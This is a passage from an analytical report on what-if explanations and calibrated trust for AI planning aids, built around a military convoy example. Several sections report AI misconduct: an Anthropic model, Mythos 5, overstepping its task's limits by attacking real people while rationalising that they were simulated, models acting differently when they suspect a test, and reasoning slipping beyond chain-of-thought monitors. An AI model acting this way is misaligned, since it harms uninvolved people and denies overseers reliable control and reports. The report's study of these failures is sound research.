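The 2025 version also gives ratings for each scenario and model, averaged over all rounds. On these averages, AXIS scored below the model alone in 23 of 50 cases, though this is a harsh test because it includes early, unfinished explanations. AXIS scored lower in 16 of the 25 cases where a driver behaved irrationally or a car was hidden from view, but in only 7 of the 25 where everyone drove sensibly and all the cars were visible. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the language models seemed to treat all drivers as rational, so they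 never tried making one behave irrationally. That would be a serious weakness in a military tool, since an enemy may well do something that looks irrational.

Because the judge was a language model, nobody tested the main question about operators, which is whether reading these explanations helps them predict the car better or know when to take over from it. One of the rated statements was that the explanation would help someone decide when to trust the car, but a language model's agreement with it is not evidence that anyone's trust became better calibrated.

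The judge also often gave lower scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, which many readers would find unnecessary. One of the expert descriptions it used is also wrong. In the first scenario the car moves right to prepare for a right turn, but the description has it moving left, so a correct explanation could have lost marks.

### When people choose the experiments

*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of experiments to people. It simulates the evacuation of 12,278 people from an outdoor university graduation ceremony. Whenever a simulated person's circumstances change, for example because of a new announcement, a language model chooses where that person will go and writes a reason. Conventional software then simulates the crowd's movement and the spread of any fire. The language model is therefore part of the simulator, whereas the cars in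 AXIS used conventional planning software.

Users can drag exits, obstacles and staff around a map, or type or speak a request such as "place another coordinator near the south side". A language model turns the request into a structured command with exact values. Users see the command first and can apply, edit or skip it. The system saves its state after every round, so users can return to an earlier round, change something and run a second version from there.

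Five emergency planners from one university used the system to plan for an active shooter. Working individually, they created 14 simulations and made 259 changes. They typically changed something, ran the simulation, and looked at individual people in the crowd to explain results that surprised them. Three times, they then branched from an earlier moment to try a different plan.

Their most useful discovery was that only one accessible exit was available under some conditions, so people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium, even with a shooter present. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier tabletop exercises. Planners can confirm it from a map of the exits, without relying on the simulation to predict the crowd's behaviour accurately.

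The planners also found faults in the simulator. With a shooter present, the simulated people gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner interviewed some of them and learned that they were trying to agree on a destination with their group before moving. Their answers helped locate the fault, although a language model's account of its own decision is not always reliable. The simulator also lacked the venue's underground tunnels and some entrances that could serve as emergency exits.

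Another planner noticed that the simulated people gave very similar answers in interviews. This impression came from a small sample, since users recorded only three interviews in the individual sessions, but Li and colleagues also say that they cannot guarantee varied behaviour. If one language model gives all 12,278 simulated people the same tendencies, they provide much less information than 12,278 people with different tendencies would. A mistaken tendency to follow announcements, for example, would affect the whole crowd, and adding more people would not correct it. A convoy simulation that used one language model for every group of raiders could have the same problem and make the enemy look far too predictable.

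The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the planners would have missed the ramp problem in another tabletop exercise. Three of the five planners had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the system's design. Li and colleagues present the system as a way to explore plans and question assumptions, and warn against treating its output as a forecast.

### Errors to look for, and the records that reveal them

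Any of these systems can give a wrong answer if its forward model is wrong. A language model adds further errors, which an operator can catch only if the software keeps the right records.

The language model may misread the question. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three language models write interactive what-if tools directly from business questions. Between 17 and 45 percent of the attempts, depending on the model, produced no working tool. Those failures were obvious, but between 36 and 82 percent of the working tools also got some part of the question wrong, most often its objective or constraints.

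In one case, the user wanted to know how much extra advertising would bring sales above $950,000. GPT-5's tool reported that the target couldn't be reached and that sales would be at most $933,027. It had applied one of the question's conditions incorrectly and searched too coarse a set of increases. Gathani and colleagues' method found a way to reach the target. A commander could likewise be told, with no sign of an error on the screen, that no plan meets the hospital's deadline when one does.

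Their method has the language model fill in a short specification that names the data to use, the outcome, the change, the constraints, the objective and the type of analysis. Conventional software then builds the tool from it. About 52 percent of the specifications were correct at first, and targeted repairs raised this to 80 percent. Because the rest were still wrong, the operator should see the specification or command next to the original question before it runs, as users of WhatIf do. For the escort question, the commander would then see the made-up 0.05.

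Some questions have no single correct reading. Two people independently recorded what each of Gathani and colleagues' 405 questions meant, and they initially disagreed on 44 percent. "What if the bridge closes?" leaves unclear when the convoy learns of the closure. In such cases the software should show both readings and let the commander choose.

A language model can also understand the question but choose a poor experiment, such as the command that looked up vehicle 2 without removing it. To catch this, the operator needs the full list of commands, with each claimed cause linked to the run that tested it. The operator could then see that no run had removed vehicle 2, and check whether every run had assumed a rational enemy.

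The language model may report the result of a good experiment badly. In one round of the AXIS tests, Llama 3.3 removed a car that it had not tested before, then based its explanation entirely on that result and ignored the earlier ones. Its scores dropped and mostly recovered in the next round. Checking the summary against the simulator's output can reveal such errors. Software can prevent some of them by copying figures directly from the output into the answer, so the language model doesn't have to retype them.

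The hardest error to notice is a fluent answer that isn't based on a simulation. Vehicle 1 had cut in and slowed down, but when GPT-4.1 explained the lane change without a simulator, it wrote, plausibly, that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, without a simulator, on 220 broad what-if questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Another language model graded how well each answer supported its causal claims and how fully it covered the important points. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 percent on this combined measure, which is not the share of answers that were correct. Convoy questions are much narrower, but Wang and colleagues found that fluent answers often skipped causal steps or drifted from the question's premise, and a hurried reader could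 easily miss either fault.

The commander can catch this error by checking a run log, provided the software creates the log independently of the language model. The log should record the settings, number of rollouts and output of every simulation, and each figure in an answer should link to its log entry. If the answer is "the hill road would be better by 1 point" and no entry contains that comparison, the commander should treat the answer as the language model's guess.

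## What the answers reveal about the system's reasoning

A run log can prove that a figure came from a simulation, but a commander may still read more into the figure than the simulation supports. In dry weather, the planning aid recommends the valley and adds, "The valley road would score 77 and the hill road 65." Many commanders would conclude that the system chose the valley because 77 is more than 65, that it would switch if the scores were reversed, and that it expects the bridge to be open. These conclusions may all be correct, but the simulation is evidence only for how the two roads would score.

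### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

| Claim | Convoy example | Evidence it needs | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the world would do | A hill trip takes 6 hours, with a 0.25 chance of losing a vehicle | Predictions that hold up against real trips | Rollouts through a tested forward model |
| What the system would do | At a closure risk of 0.6, it would recommend the hills | The same system's choice in the changed situation | Replay |
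| What the system expects | It expects to find the bridge closed on one valley trip in ten | A record of the predictions behind its estimates | Belief maps, or value estimates divided by objective or time step |
| How the system reaches its choice | It compares average scores and takes the higher | Access to the process, or tests that rule out the alternatives | Readable code, or replays chosen to separate rival explanations |

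Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. An explanation can be faithful and still be wrong about the world. For example, the convoy system that learned from an unusually wet month greatly overestimates how often a bridge will be closed, and an explanation that reports this estimate is faithful.

Replay is the most direct evidence of what a system would do, and it also narrows down how the system might be choosing. If the recommendation changes when the closure risk rises, that risk must affect the choice somehow. But a system that ignored the risk to vehicles and took whichever road was faster on average would make the same choices as the score-based aid, picking the valley at a closure risk of 0.1 and the hills at 0.6. Deleting the risk to vehicles would not distinguish the two systems in either case, because the score-based aid's choices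 would stay the same. The hill road would score 70, below the valley road's 77 in dry weather and above its 62 in the rain.

The same problem affects AXIS's explanation of why vehicle 0 changed lanes. The run without vehicle 1 showed that the lane change depended on vehicle 1, but the final explanation also attributed it to vehicle 1 slowing vehicle 0 down. A car that changed lanes whenever anything cut in front of it, at any speed, would have produced the same result. A run in which vehicle 1 cut in without braking could show whether vehicle 0 was responding to the slowdown or just to being cut off.

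Reward decomposition can describe how a system chooses only if the system adds up the parts of the reward and picks the option with the highest total. For any other system, the chart shows how the options compare on the written score, which may not have influenced the decision.

### A correct simulation of the wrong thing

If engineers attach an accurate forward model to the aid based on map distance, the model's scores can agree with the aid's recommendations for a long time. Suppose the closure risk stays below 0.5 for a month, and both favour the valley every day. After thirty days of agreement, the commander would have some reason to think that the recommendation comes from the simulation. If rain then pushes the risk above 0.5, the simulation will favour the hills while the aid still recommends the valley.

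The thirty matches were weak evidence because both methods would have given the same answer on those days. Many current planning tools have a similar design. In the COA-GPT tests, for instance, a language model wrote the plans and a video game scored them. The scores show how the plans performed in the game, but not why the model proposed them. A tool could prevent some confusion by labelling such figures "calculated separately from the recommendation".

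### Consequences missing from the list

Suppose the hill road is a single track through a village, and a passing convoy would block the village's only ambulance route for three hours. In the rain, the aid recommends the hills and lists these consequences: the supplies arrive, the trip takes 6 hours, and there is a 0.25 chance of losing a vehicle. The list is accurate, but it omits the blocked ambulance route because the score counts only delivery, hours and vehicles. A commander could easily assume that the list includes all the important consequences.

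An explanation can omit the blocked ambulance for several reasons. If the forward model doesn't include the village, no number of rollouts will reveal the problem. If the model does track traffic through the village, the blocked ambulance will appear in the simulated futures, but people will see it only if the display includes it. A chart of rewards would leave it out because it earns no reward. The translated outcomes in van der Waa and colleagues' method would also leave it out unless a developer had built a concept for it. Developers may also remove information on purpose, as they did with the squad-level explanations in Full Spectrum Command.

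Changing the weights can't reveal a consequence that is missing from the score, because it has no weight to change. A better question is "what if an ambulance needs the hill road?" If entering that fact changes nothing, or there is nowhere to enter it, the system did not take ambulances into account. The commander can then work out whether the omission matters. At 5 points per hour, the hill road's 3-point lead equals 36 minutes of travel time. A commander who would accept a delay of more than 36 minutes to keep the ambulance route open should overrule the system and take the valley.

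An explanation that leaves out the ambulance can be faithful, since the system never evaluated it. Mentioning the ambulance would tell the commander more about the world, but listing it among the system's reasons would misdescribe the decision. The screen therefore needs to separate the two kinds of information, for example by listing the consequences the system evaluated apart from everything else that differs between the simulated futures.

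### Learned objectives that differ from written ones

In the cases discussed so far, the system pursues the written score. A trained system may instead have learned to pursue something else that happened to accompany a high score during training.

Suppose engineers train a neural network on convoys that travelled when the closure risk was either 0.1 or 0.6, rewarding it with the usual score. The network could earn the highest possible reward by learning to compare scores or by learning to take the road that is faster on average, because both rules choose the same road at each of those risks. They choose different roads when the closure risk is between one third and one half. At 0.4, a valley trip averages 6.4 hours against 6 for the hills, so a network that had learned to take the faster road would choose the hills. A network that had learned to compare scores would choose the valley, which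 scores 68 against 65 because it puts no vehicles at risk.

An explanation built from the written score would hide this. In the rain, it would show the hill road gaining 8 points on time and losing 5 on vehicles, as if the network had weighed one against the other, although its calculation never included vehicles. A chart of the network's own learned values could be more faithful, but only if the engineers had trained the network to keep a separate value for each objective and to choose by their total.

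Confirming such a mismatch in a large language model is much harder, partly because outsiders rarely know the details of its training. The best-documented recent candidate is Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that took unauthorized actions against real people during a security test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as a failure of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 had a legitimate task, and the people it targeted were not involved in that task. The model justified its actions by stating that these people were simulated.

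Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the target was simulated. Every one they observed favoured the conclusion that it was, which would have allowed the model to carry on. Careless reasoning alone should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than Anthropic models that are less capable overall, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. In 100 further simulated scenarios, when Mythos 5 stopped short of the full attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while several other models mostly cited the harm or the limits of the task.

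One would expect this pattern from a model that had learned to give finishing its task much more weight than keeping within the task's limits. Järviniemi and colleagues think that training may have favoured task completion, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training. They also suggest that the model's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Under either explanation, the reason the model gave for acting was a poor indication of why it acted.

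### Asking a language model what it would do

An operator with a language model can skip the replay and ask, "What would you recommend if the bridge were closed?" The reply is a prediction of the model's own behaviour, and researchers can check it by putting the model in that situation. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes some very small tests of this kind. In one, a model has to name the first, second or third word of the answer it would give to a question. In another, it has to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would favour after reasoning step by step.

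*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. Several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, predicted their own outputs somewhat well. But when two decision rules applied equally well to a situation, models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would use. In another experiment, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour, which suggests some kind of privileged access.

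A commander usually needs a prediction of something broader than the next word, such as how often a planning aid would abandon good advice if an officer objected. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such predictions on nine underlying models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and ran three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their nine sets of behavioural tests covered topics such as bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, separately for each academic subject, and then asked the model to predict those rates.

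The table shows how well different predictions matched the measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Information given | Who or what the prediction comes from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's results in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
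| The model's results in other situations | A different model acting as analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| None | Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself seemed to work only about as well as asking about AI agents in general, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Each model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models had a general theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own peculiarities.

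The models also made flattering predictions about themselves. On the six sets of tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure in any subject, but it did, more often in some subjects than in others. A planning aid's assurance that "I would not recommend a plan that breaks the rules of engagement" is therefore weak evidence of what it would do.

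These results are limited partly because models mostly find the same academic subjects hard, so a knowledge test leaves little that is specific to one model to predict. Models differ more on longer tasks, but there the "exact test questions" included only the opening situation, from which a long interaction is hard to predict. The larger, more advanced models showed no detectable advantage, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small one.

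Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions about that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model acted before training. This may also help explain the more positive earlier results. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes something about its answer to a single prompt while processing that prompt, and training can teach it to report this. But no single computation contains how often the model would do something across hundreds of situations.

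#### Naming the change that would reverse a decision

An operator can ask what would have to change for the system to decide differently, rather than what it would do in a given situation. For the score-based convoy aid, the closure risk would have to rise from 0.1 to just over 0.5. An answer of 0.15 would sound precise but be false, because the decision would not change at that risk. It would be correct to answer that the decision would change if the bridge were certain to be closed, but that would hardly help a commander who wants to know how much rain to worry about.

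*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of failure. The researchers gave seven language models simple decisions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. Age and education had only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask about every one and map exactly where each model's answer changed. They did the same for two other tasks, on house prices and heart disease. For each case, the model then had to change the details so that it would have given the opposite answer. The researchers checked the changed case in a fresh conversation, where the model could not see its original answer.

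On the income task, the models' changes reversed the decision 97 percent of the time on average, but the changes were often far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the biggest house available, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46 percent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest working change only about 15 percent of the time.

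A review of 30 samples of one model's written reasoning suggests that its what-if explanations failed because it never predicted how it would answer the altered question, although it worked out distances correctly. Telling it to make that prediction raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent. Unstable decisions did not cause the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for another model, 91 percent of its unsuccessful changes failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the problem either, at least for o3, which identified the nearest of four cases every time in a separate test.

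Newer models may do better than these, which are now old, although Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between general ability and success. A planning tool can avoid the problem by rerunning the decision with the proposed change before showing that change to the commander. It could then search for the smallest change that works, as a replay tool would.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how far a model's changes overlap with the evidence that people marked as important. This overlap is easy to confuse with faithfulness, but a change could match human judgement perfectly and still leave the model's answer the same. Such a change would explain well why a person might decide differently, but it would be a poor explanation of the model's behaviour.

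#### What a model says when asked and what it does

The investigation of Mythos 5 found a similar gap in a setting where mistakes could do more harm than wrong predictions about house prices. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the model's work from just before a harmful step and added facts indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the target and the limits of the exercise.

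After about four added facts, the model usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the limits. But its behaviour did not change, and even with 16 added facts it continued the attack in every observed run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Operators would normally put such an instruction in the task itself, where it might have worked better, but the result is still worrying.

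Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they answered that continuing would cause real harm. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When asked only whether the target was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

A direct question may prompt a model to consider harm, while a long task may never raise the subject. Depending on the model, written reasoning explicitly considered harm in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which the model attacked. So a commander who asks a planning aid "would this plan endanger civilians?" may get a sensible answer from a system that did not consider civilians when it wrote the plan. The answer is useful as a second opinion on the plan, but it isn't evidence of how the system made it.

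### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text seems like the ideal source for an explanation because the model produces it while deciding. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical use, in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written plans. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the chain of thought and called it crucial to understanding the incident, but acknowledged that they had no clear way to verify it.

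Written steps are most informative when a model can't reach its answer without them, which is becoming less common. In pre-deployment tests of recent models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that help monitors catch undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take about 6 minutes.

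Comparing two roads takes a student far less than 40 minutes. A planning aid built on such a model could choose the valley before writing anything. The page of reasoning that followed could be sound and relevant yet unnecessary to the choice, and the commander could not tell from the text alone whether it was.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that learn to predict text better in the first stage of training are also better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects written reasoning to become less useful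 for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

A model that can reason silently may not have done so in a particular case. One partial check is to edit the written steps and see whether the answer changes. If someone replaces a closure risk of 0.1 with 0.6 halfway through the reasoning and the model still recommends the valley, the written comparison probably wasn't producing the recommendation. If the model switches to the hills, the text has some influence, although other reasoning may also be involved.

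### Testing explanations against behaviour

The strongest defence of what-if explanations is that people can test them. An explanation of how a system chooses implies predictions about what it will do in new situations. A tester can write down those predictions, run the system on cases that weren't used to produce the explanation, and count how many predictions are correct.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. The observer sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly different one, once with the model's explanation and once without it. The paper reports that language models' explanations of their own answers make these predictions more accurate.

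This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's more negative results. An explanation of an answer may contain useful details about the case even if the model has little information about its own general tendencies. But their comparisons also suggest another test, in which the observer also gets an explanation of the same answer from a different model. If that explanation helps just as much, the first model's explanation provides good information about the problem but no special insight into the model itself.

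The choice of test cases matters more than their number. Suppose the convoy network prefers the faster road but is explained as comparing scores. If closure risks are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the two rules disagree only when the risk is between one third and one half. The false explanation would therefore predict the network correctly 83 percent of the time, which would sound quite good in a tester's report. A single test at a risk of 0.4 would expose the mistake, because the explanation predicts the valley and the network takes the hills. Testers should therefore think of other rules the system might be following and look for cases where those rules give different answers.

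If a system passes many such tests, the operator has good reason to rely on the explanation when predicting it in similar situations, which is enough for many purposes. The tests don't prove that the explanation describes the real process, since two different processes can give the same answers in every case tried. This matters in unfamiliar situations, which are common in war, because the two processes may then give different answers. The results also apply only to the version tested, because further training can change the behaviour without changing the explanation. Nor do they show that the system is right about the world, since a network that has learned the wrong closure risk would be just as predictable as an accurate one.

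A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In their 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models took far fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. A commander has the same difficulty if a planning aid performs impeccably in exercises that it could recognise as exercises.

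Evidence from inside the system could help. A neural network turns its input into an answer through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. An engineer might find a pattern of activations in the convoy network that rises and falls with the risk to vehicles. That would show that the network has the information, but not that it uses it. To test whether it does, the engineer would have to suppress the pattern while leaving the inputs alone. At a closure risk of 0.4, this should make a network that compares scores switch from the valley to the hills, because the hill road would then score 70 against the valley road's 68. If the network's choices never change, however the engineer alters the pattern, the risk to vehicles probably doesn't influence them.

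For large language models, this kind of evidence is promising but incomplete. Blandfort and Pawar cite research by Anthropic that found some introspection at the level of activations, stronger in more capable models. But they found no such trend in models' descriptions of their behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* argues that a model may predict itself well because it uses the same learned concepts to predict its behaviour as to produce it, without any explicit awareness of how it processes information.

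## How explanation could produce calibrated trust, and how to measure it

Even if engineers have tested the convoy system thoroughly and its what-if answers are faithful, a commander who reads those answers could still follow the system's wrong recommendations and overrule its correct ones. The answers help the mission only if they improve the commander's choice of which recommendations to follow.

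### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish two ways for trust to be badly calibrated. Operators over-trust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators under-trust a system, which Lee and See call distrust, when their trust falls short of its capabilities. For example, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

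An operator can have the right amount of trust on average and still misjudge every case. Suppose the convoy aid makes as many recommendations in dry weather as in rain, and is right 95 percent of the time in dry weather and 65 percent of the time in rain. A commander who always expects it to be right 80 percent of the time is correct on average, but trusts it too little in dry weather and too much in rain. Lee and See call the ability to track such differences "resolution". They use "specificity" for trust in a particular function or at a particular moment, as when a commander relies on the aid's travel times but not on its estimate of the raiders.

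A record of past results is probably the quickest way to set the overall level of trust. What-if answers concern one decision at a time, so they seem better suited to improving the resolution and specificity of that trust.

Reliance depends on other factors besides trust, such as operators' workload and their confidence in their own judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so trust accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in reliance.

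### From an answer to a good decision

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out a common hypothesis that good explanations give users a good mental model, or understanding of how the system works, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The hypothesis holds for what-if answers only if the answers are accurate, operators understand them, the answers help operators tell good advice from bad, and operators act on the difference.

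An answer can be inaccurate about the world or about the system. If the forward model underestimates losses on the hill road, even a commander who understands the answer will be misled about the road. If the answer is right about the road but doesn't reflect how the system makes recommendations, the commander will be misled about what the system will recommend next time.

An operator can misunderstand an accurate answer, for example by reading an average score of 65 as a forecast for one trip. Asking operators whether they understood is a weak check, so it is better to have them predict what the aid would recommend at a new closure risk before they see its answer, and count how often they are right.

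An accurate and well-understood answer may still be useless for telling good advice from bad. "The valley road puts no vehicles at risk" is true whether the bridge is open or closed, so it can't help a commander spot the days when taking the valley road is a mistake. If the answer is instead "The aid assumes a 0.1 chance that the bridge is closed", a commander who has just spoken to the engineers at the bridge may have a better estimate. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) argues similarly for showing operators a system's reasoning, because operators may have intelligence reports that the system lacks and can notice that it planned around a constraint that no longer matters.

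The benefit is smaller if the operator already has all the information the system used. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that an explanation would not change the choice of a perfectly rational person who could already see all the inputs and the recommendation. Explanations can still help real people, who overlook things and get tired, but a planning aid should prioritize the assumptions the commander hasn't seen.

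*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) argues that explanations should expose wrong outputs as well as increase trust. Many researchers have expected only the increase, which the paper calls the explainability-trust hypothesis. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls it a false assumption that explanations calibrate trust, citing evidence that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, which would raise trust in good and bad advice alike.

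What-if tools have some protection against this because the operator chooses the question. A commander can ask a question whose answer would differ if the advice were bad, such as "How likely would a closure have to be before you chose the hills?" The protection disappears if the commander only asks questions likely to confirm the recommendation.

Finally, a commander may see that the advice is bad and follow it anyway. There may be no time to change the plan, or headquarters may require a written justification for rejecting the advice but not for following it. There may also be no obvious alternative. When there are only two roads, rejecting one selects the other, but a commander who rejects one of the 8,640 plans in Bagci and colleagues' air missions still has to find a better one.

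### What to measure

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. The most widely used has 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust, and its designers intended it to produce a single score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted two separate scales better than one. A commander may value the convoy aid and also be wary of it, and a single score would hide that combination.

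Neither scale measures calibration by itself. A trust score of 6 out of 7 is appropriate only if the system is reliable. Hoffman and colleagues' questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations includes a statement that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the system. Agreement shows that users believe they can judge this, but researchers must observe their behavior to check whether they can.

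The most direct behavioural measures are how often operators follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance). Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported joint accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. A study that reports only one of these three measures can make a harmful explanation look good.

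### One hundred recommendations

Suppose a planning aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Each recommendation is between two options, so an operator who rejects a wrong one chooses the right option. Three versions of the aid make the same recommendations. The first gives no explanation. The second gives a persuasive explanation that sounds equally good whether the advice is right or wrong. The third gives an informative explanation that states the aid's main assumptions. The operator rejects the advice when an assumption looks false, which happens with 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 6 of the 80 right ones.

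| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, of 80 | 70 | 76 | 74 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 20 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 78 | 78 | 88 |

With the persuasive explanation, the operator follows 94 recommendations instead of 82 but makes no more correct decisions, and has become worse at telling good advice from bad. A trust questionnaire would probably still show an increase, and the developers might report a success. Without an explanation, the operator followed 87.5 percent of right advice and 60 percent of wrong advice, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. The persuasive explanation shrinks the gap to 5 points, and the informative one widens it to 62.5. The persuasive explanation's effect is a realistic worry, since *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people follow advice more often, with no measurable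 difference in the increase between right and wrong advice.

Joint accuracy also needs to be compared with the accuracy of the AI alone. An operator who followed every recommendation would make 80 correct decisions, so human supervision makes the results slightly worse in the first two columns.

The operator's decisions without an explanation suggest both too little and too much reliance on the aid, a puzzle that Guo and colleagues describe. The operator made 78 correct decisions, fewer than always following the aid would have produced, yet 12 of the 22 errors came from following wrong advice.

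To resolve this, we need to know what the operator would have chosen alone. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their decision. Suppose our operator does the same and is right 70 times at first, in 56 cases where the aid is also right and 14 where it is wrong. Suppose also that the operator never changes a decision when the aid agrees with it. The operator and the aid disagree in 38 cases, and the aid is right in 24 of them.

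If the available evidence is enough to settle every disagreement correctly, the best possible total is 94, because the operator and the aid are both wrong in the other six cases. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from the best possible result into the part caused by following the aid too often or too rarely overall and the part caused by following it in the wrong cases.

| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
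|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice, of 24 | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Switched to wrong advice, of 14 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Lost by following too often or too seldom | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Lost by following in the wrong cases | 12 | 8 | 0 |

Without an explanation, the operator sides with the aid in 20 disagreements when the ideal number is 24, so reliance is slightly too low. An operator who sided with it 20 times but chose the cases perfectly would make 90 correct decisions. The other 12 losses come from choosing the wrong cases, and encouraging more trust would do little to prevent them.

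The drop from 12 to 8 in the last row of the persuasive column does not reflect better judgement. This operator sides with the aid in 32 of the 38 disagreements, and choosing 32 at random would have included about 20 of the 24 good recommendations anyway. With the informative explanation, the operator is a little too sceptical and rejects six good recommendations, but every switch is to the right answer.

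These totals treat all errors as equally serious. Suppose following a bad plan is five times as serious as rejecting a good one. The weighted total is then 70 without an explanation (10 + 5 × 12), 94 with the persuasive explanation and 36 with the informative one. The persuasive explanation is now clearly the worst, although it tied with no explanation on accuracy.

One commander's reliance on an aid is hard to measure precisely. If a commander follows 12 of 20 wrong recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. Measurement is even harder with a more accurate aid, because one that is right 95 percent of the time makes only five errors in 100 recommendations. Trainers can plant extra errors in an exercise, but too many would teach the commander to trust the aid less than its accuracy warrants.

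### Whether commanders need explanations at all

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design and repair military AI. For the people who use it in combat, predictable behaviour within a practised team matters much more. Wood compares an opaque AI system to a combat dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's reasons, but its handler learns when it will behave well. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining dogs in general but still predict this dog's behaviour less accurately than its handler does.

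Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. Short ones may leave out the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and long ones take too much time to read in combat. Having explanations might persuade an armed force that anyone with general training can operate any system, or providing them might become a formality before deployment. Wood thinks teamwork and communication matter more, and gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Wood attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork and communication that a more explainable combat system would not have prevented.

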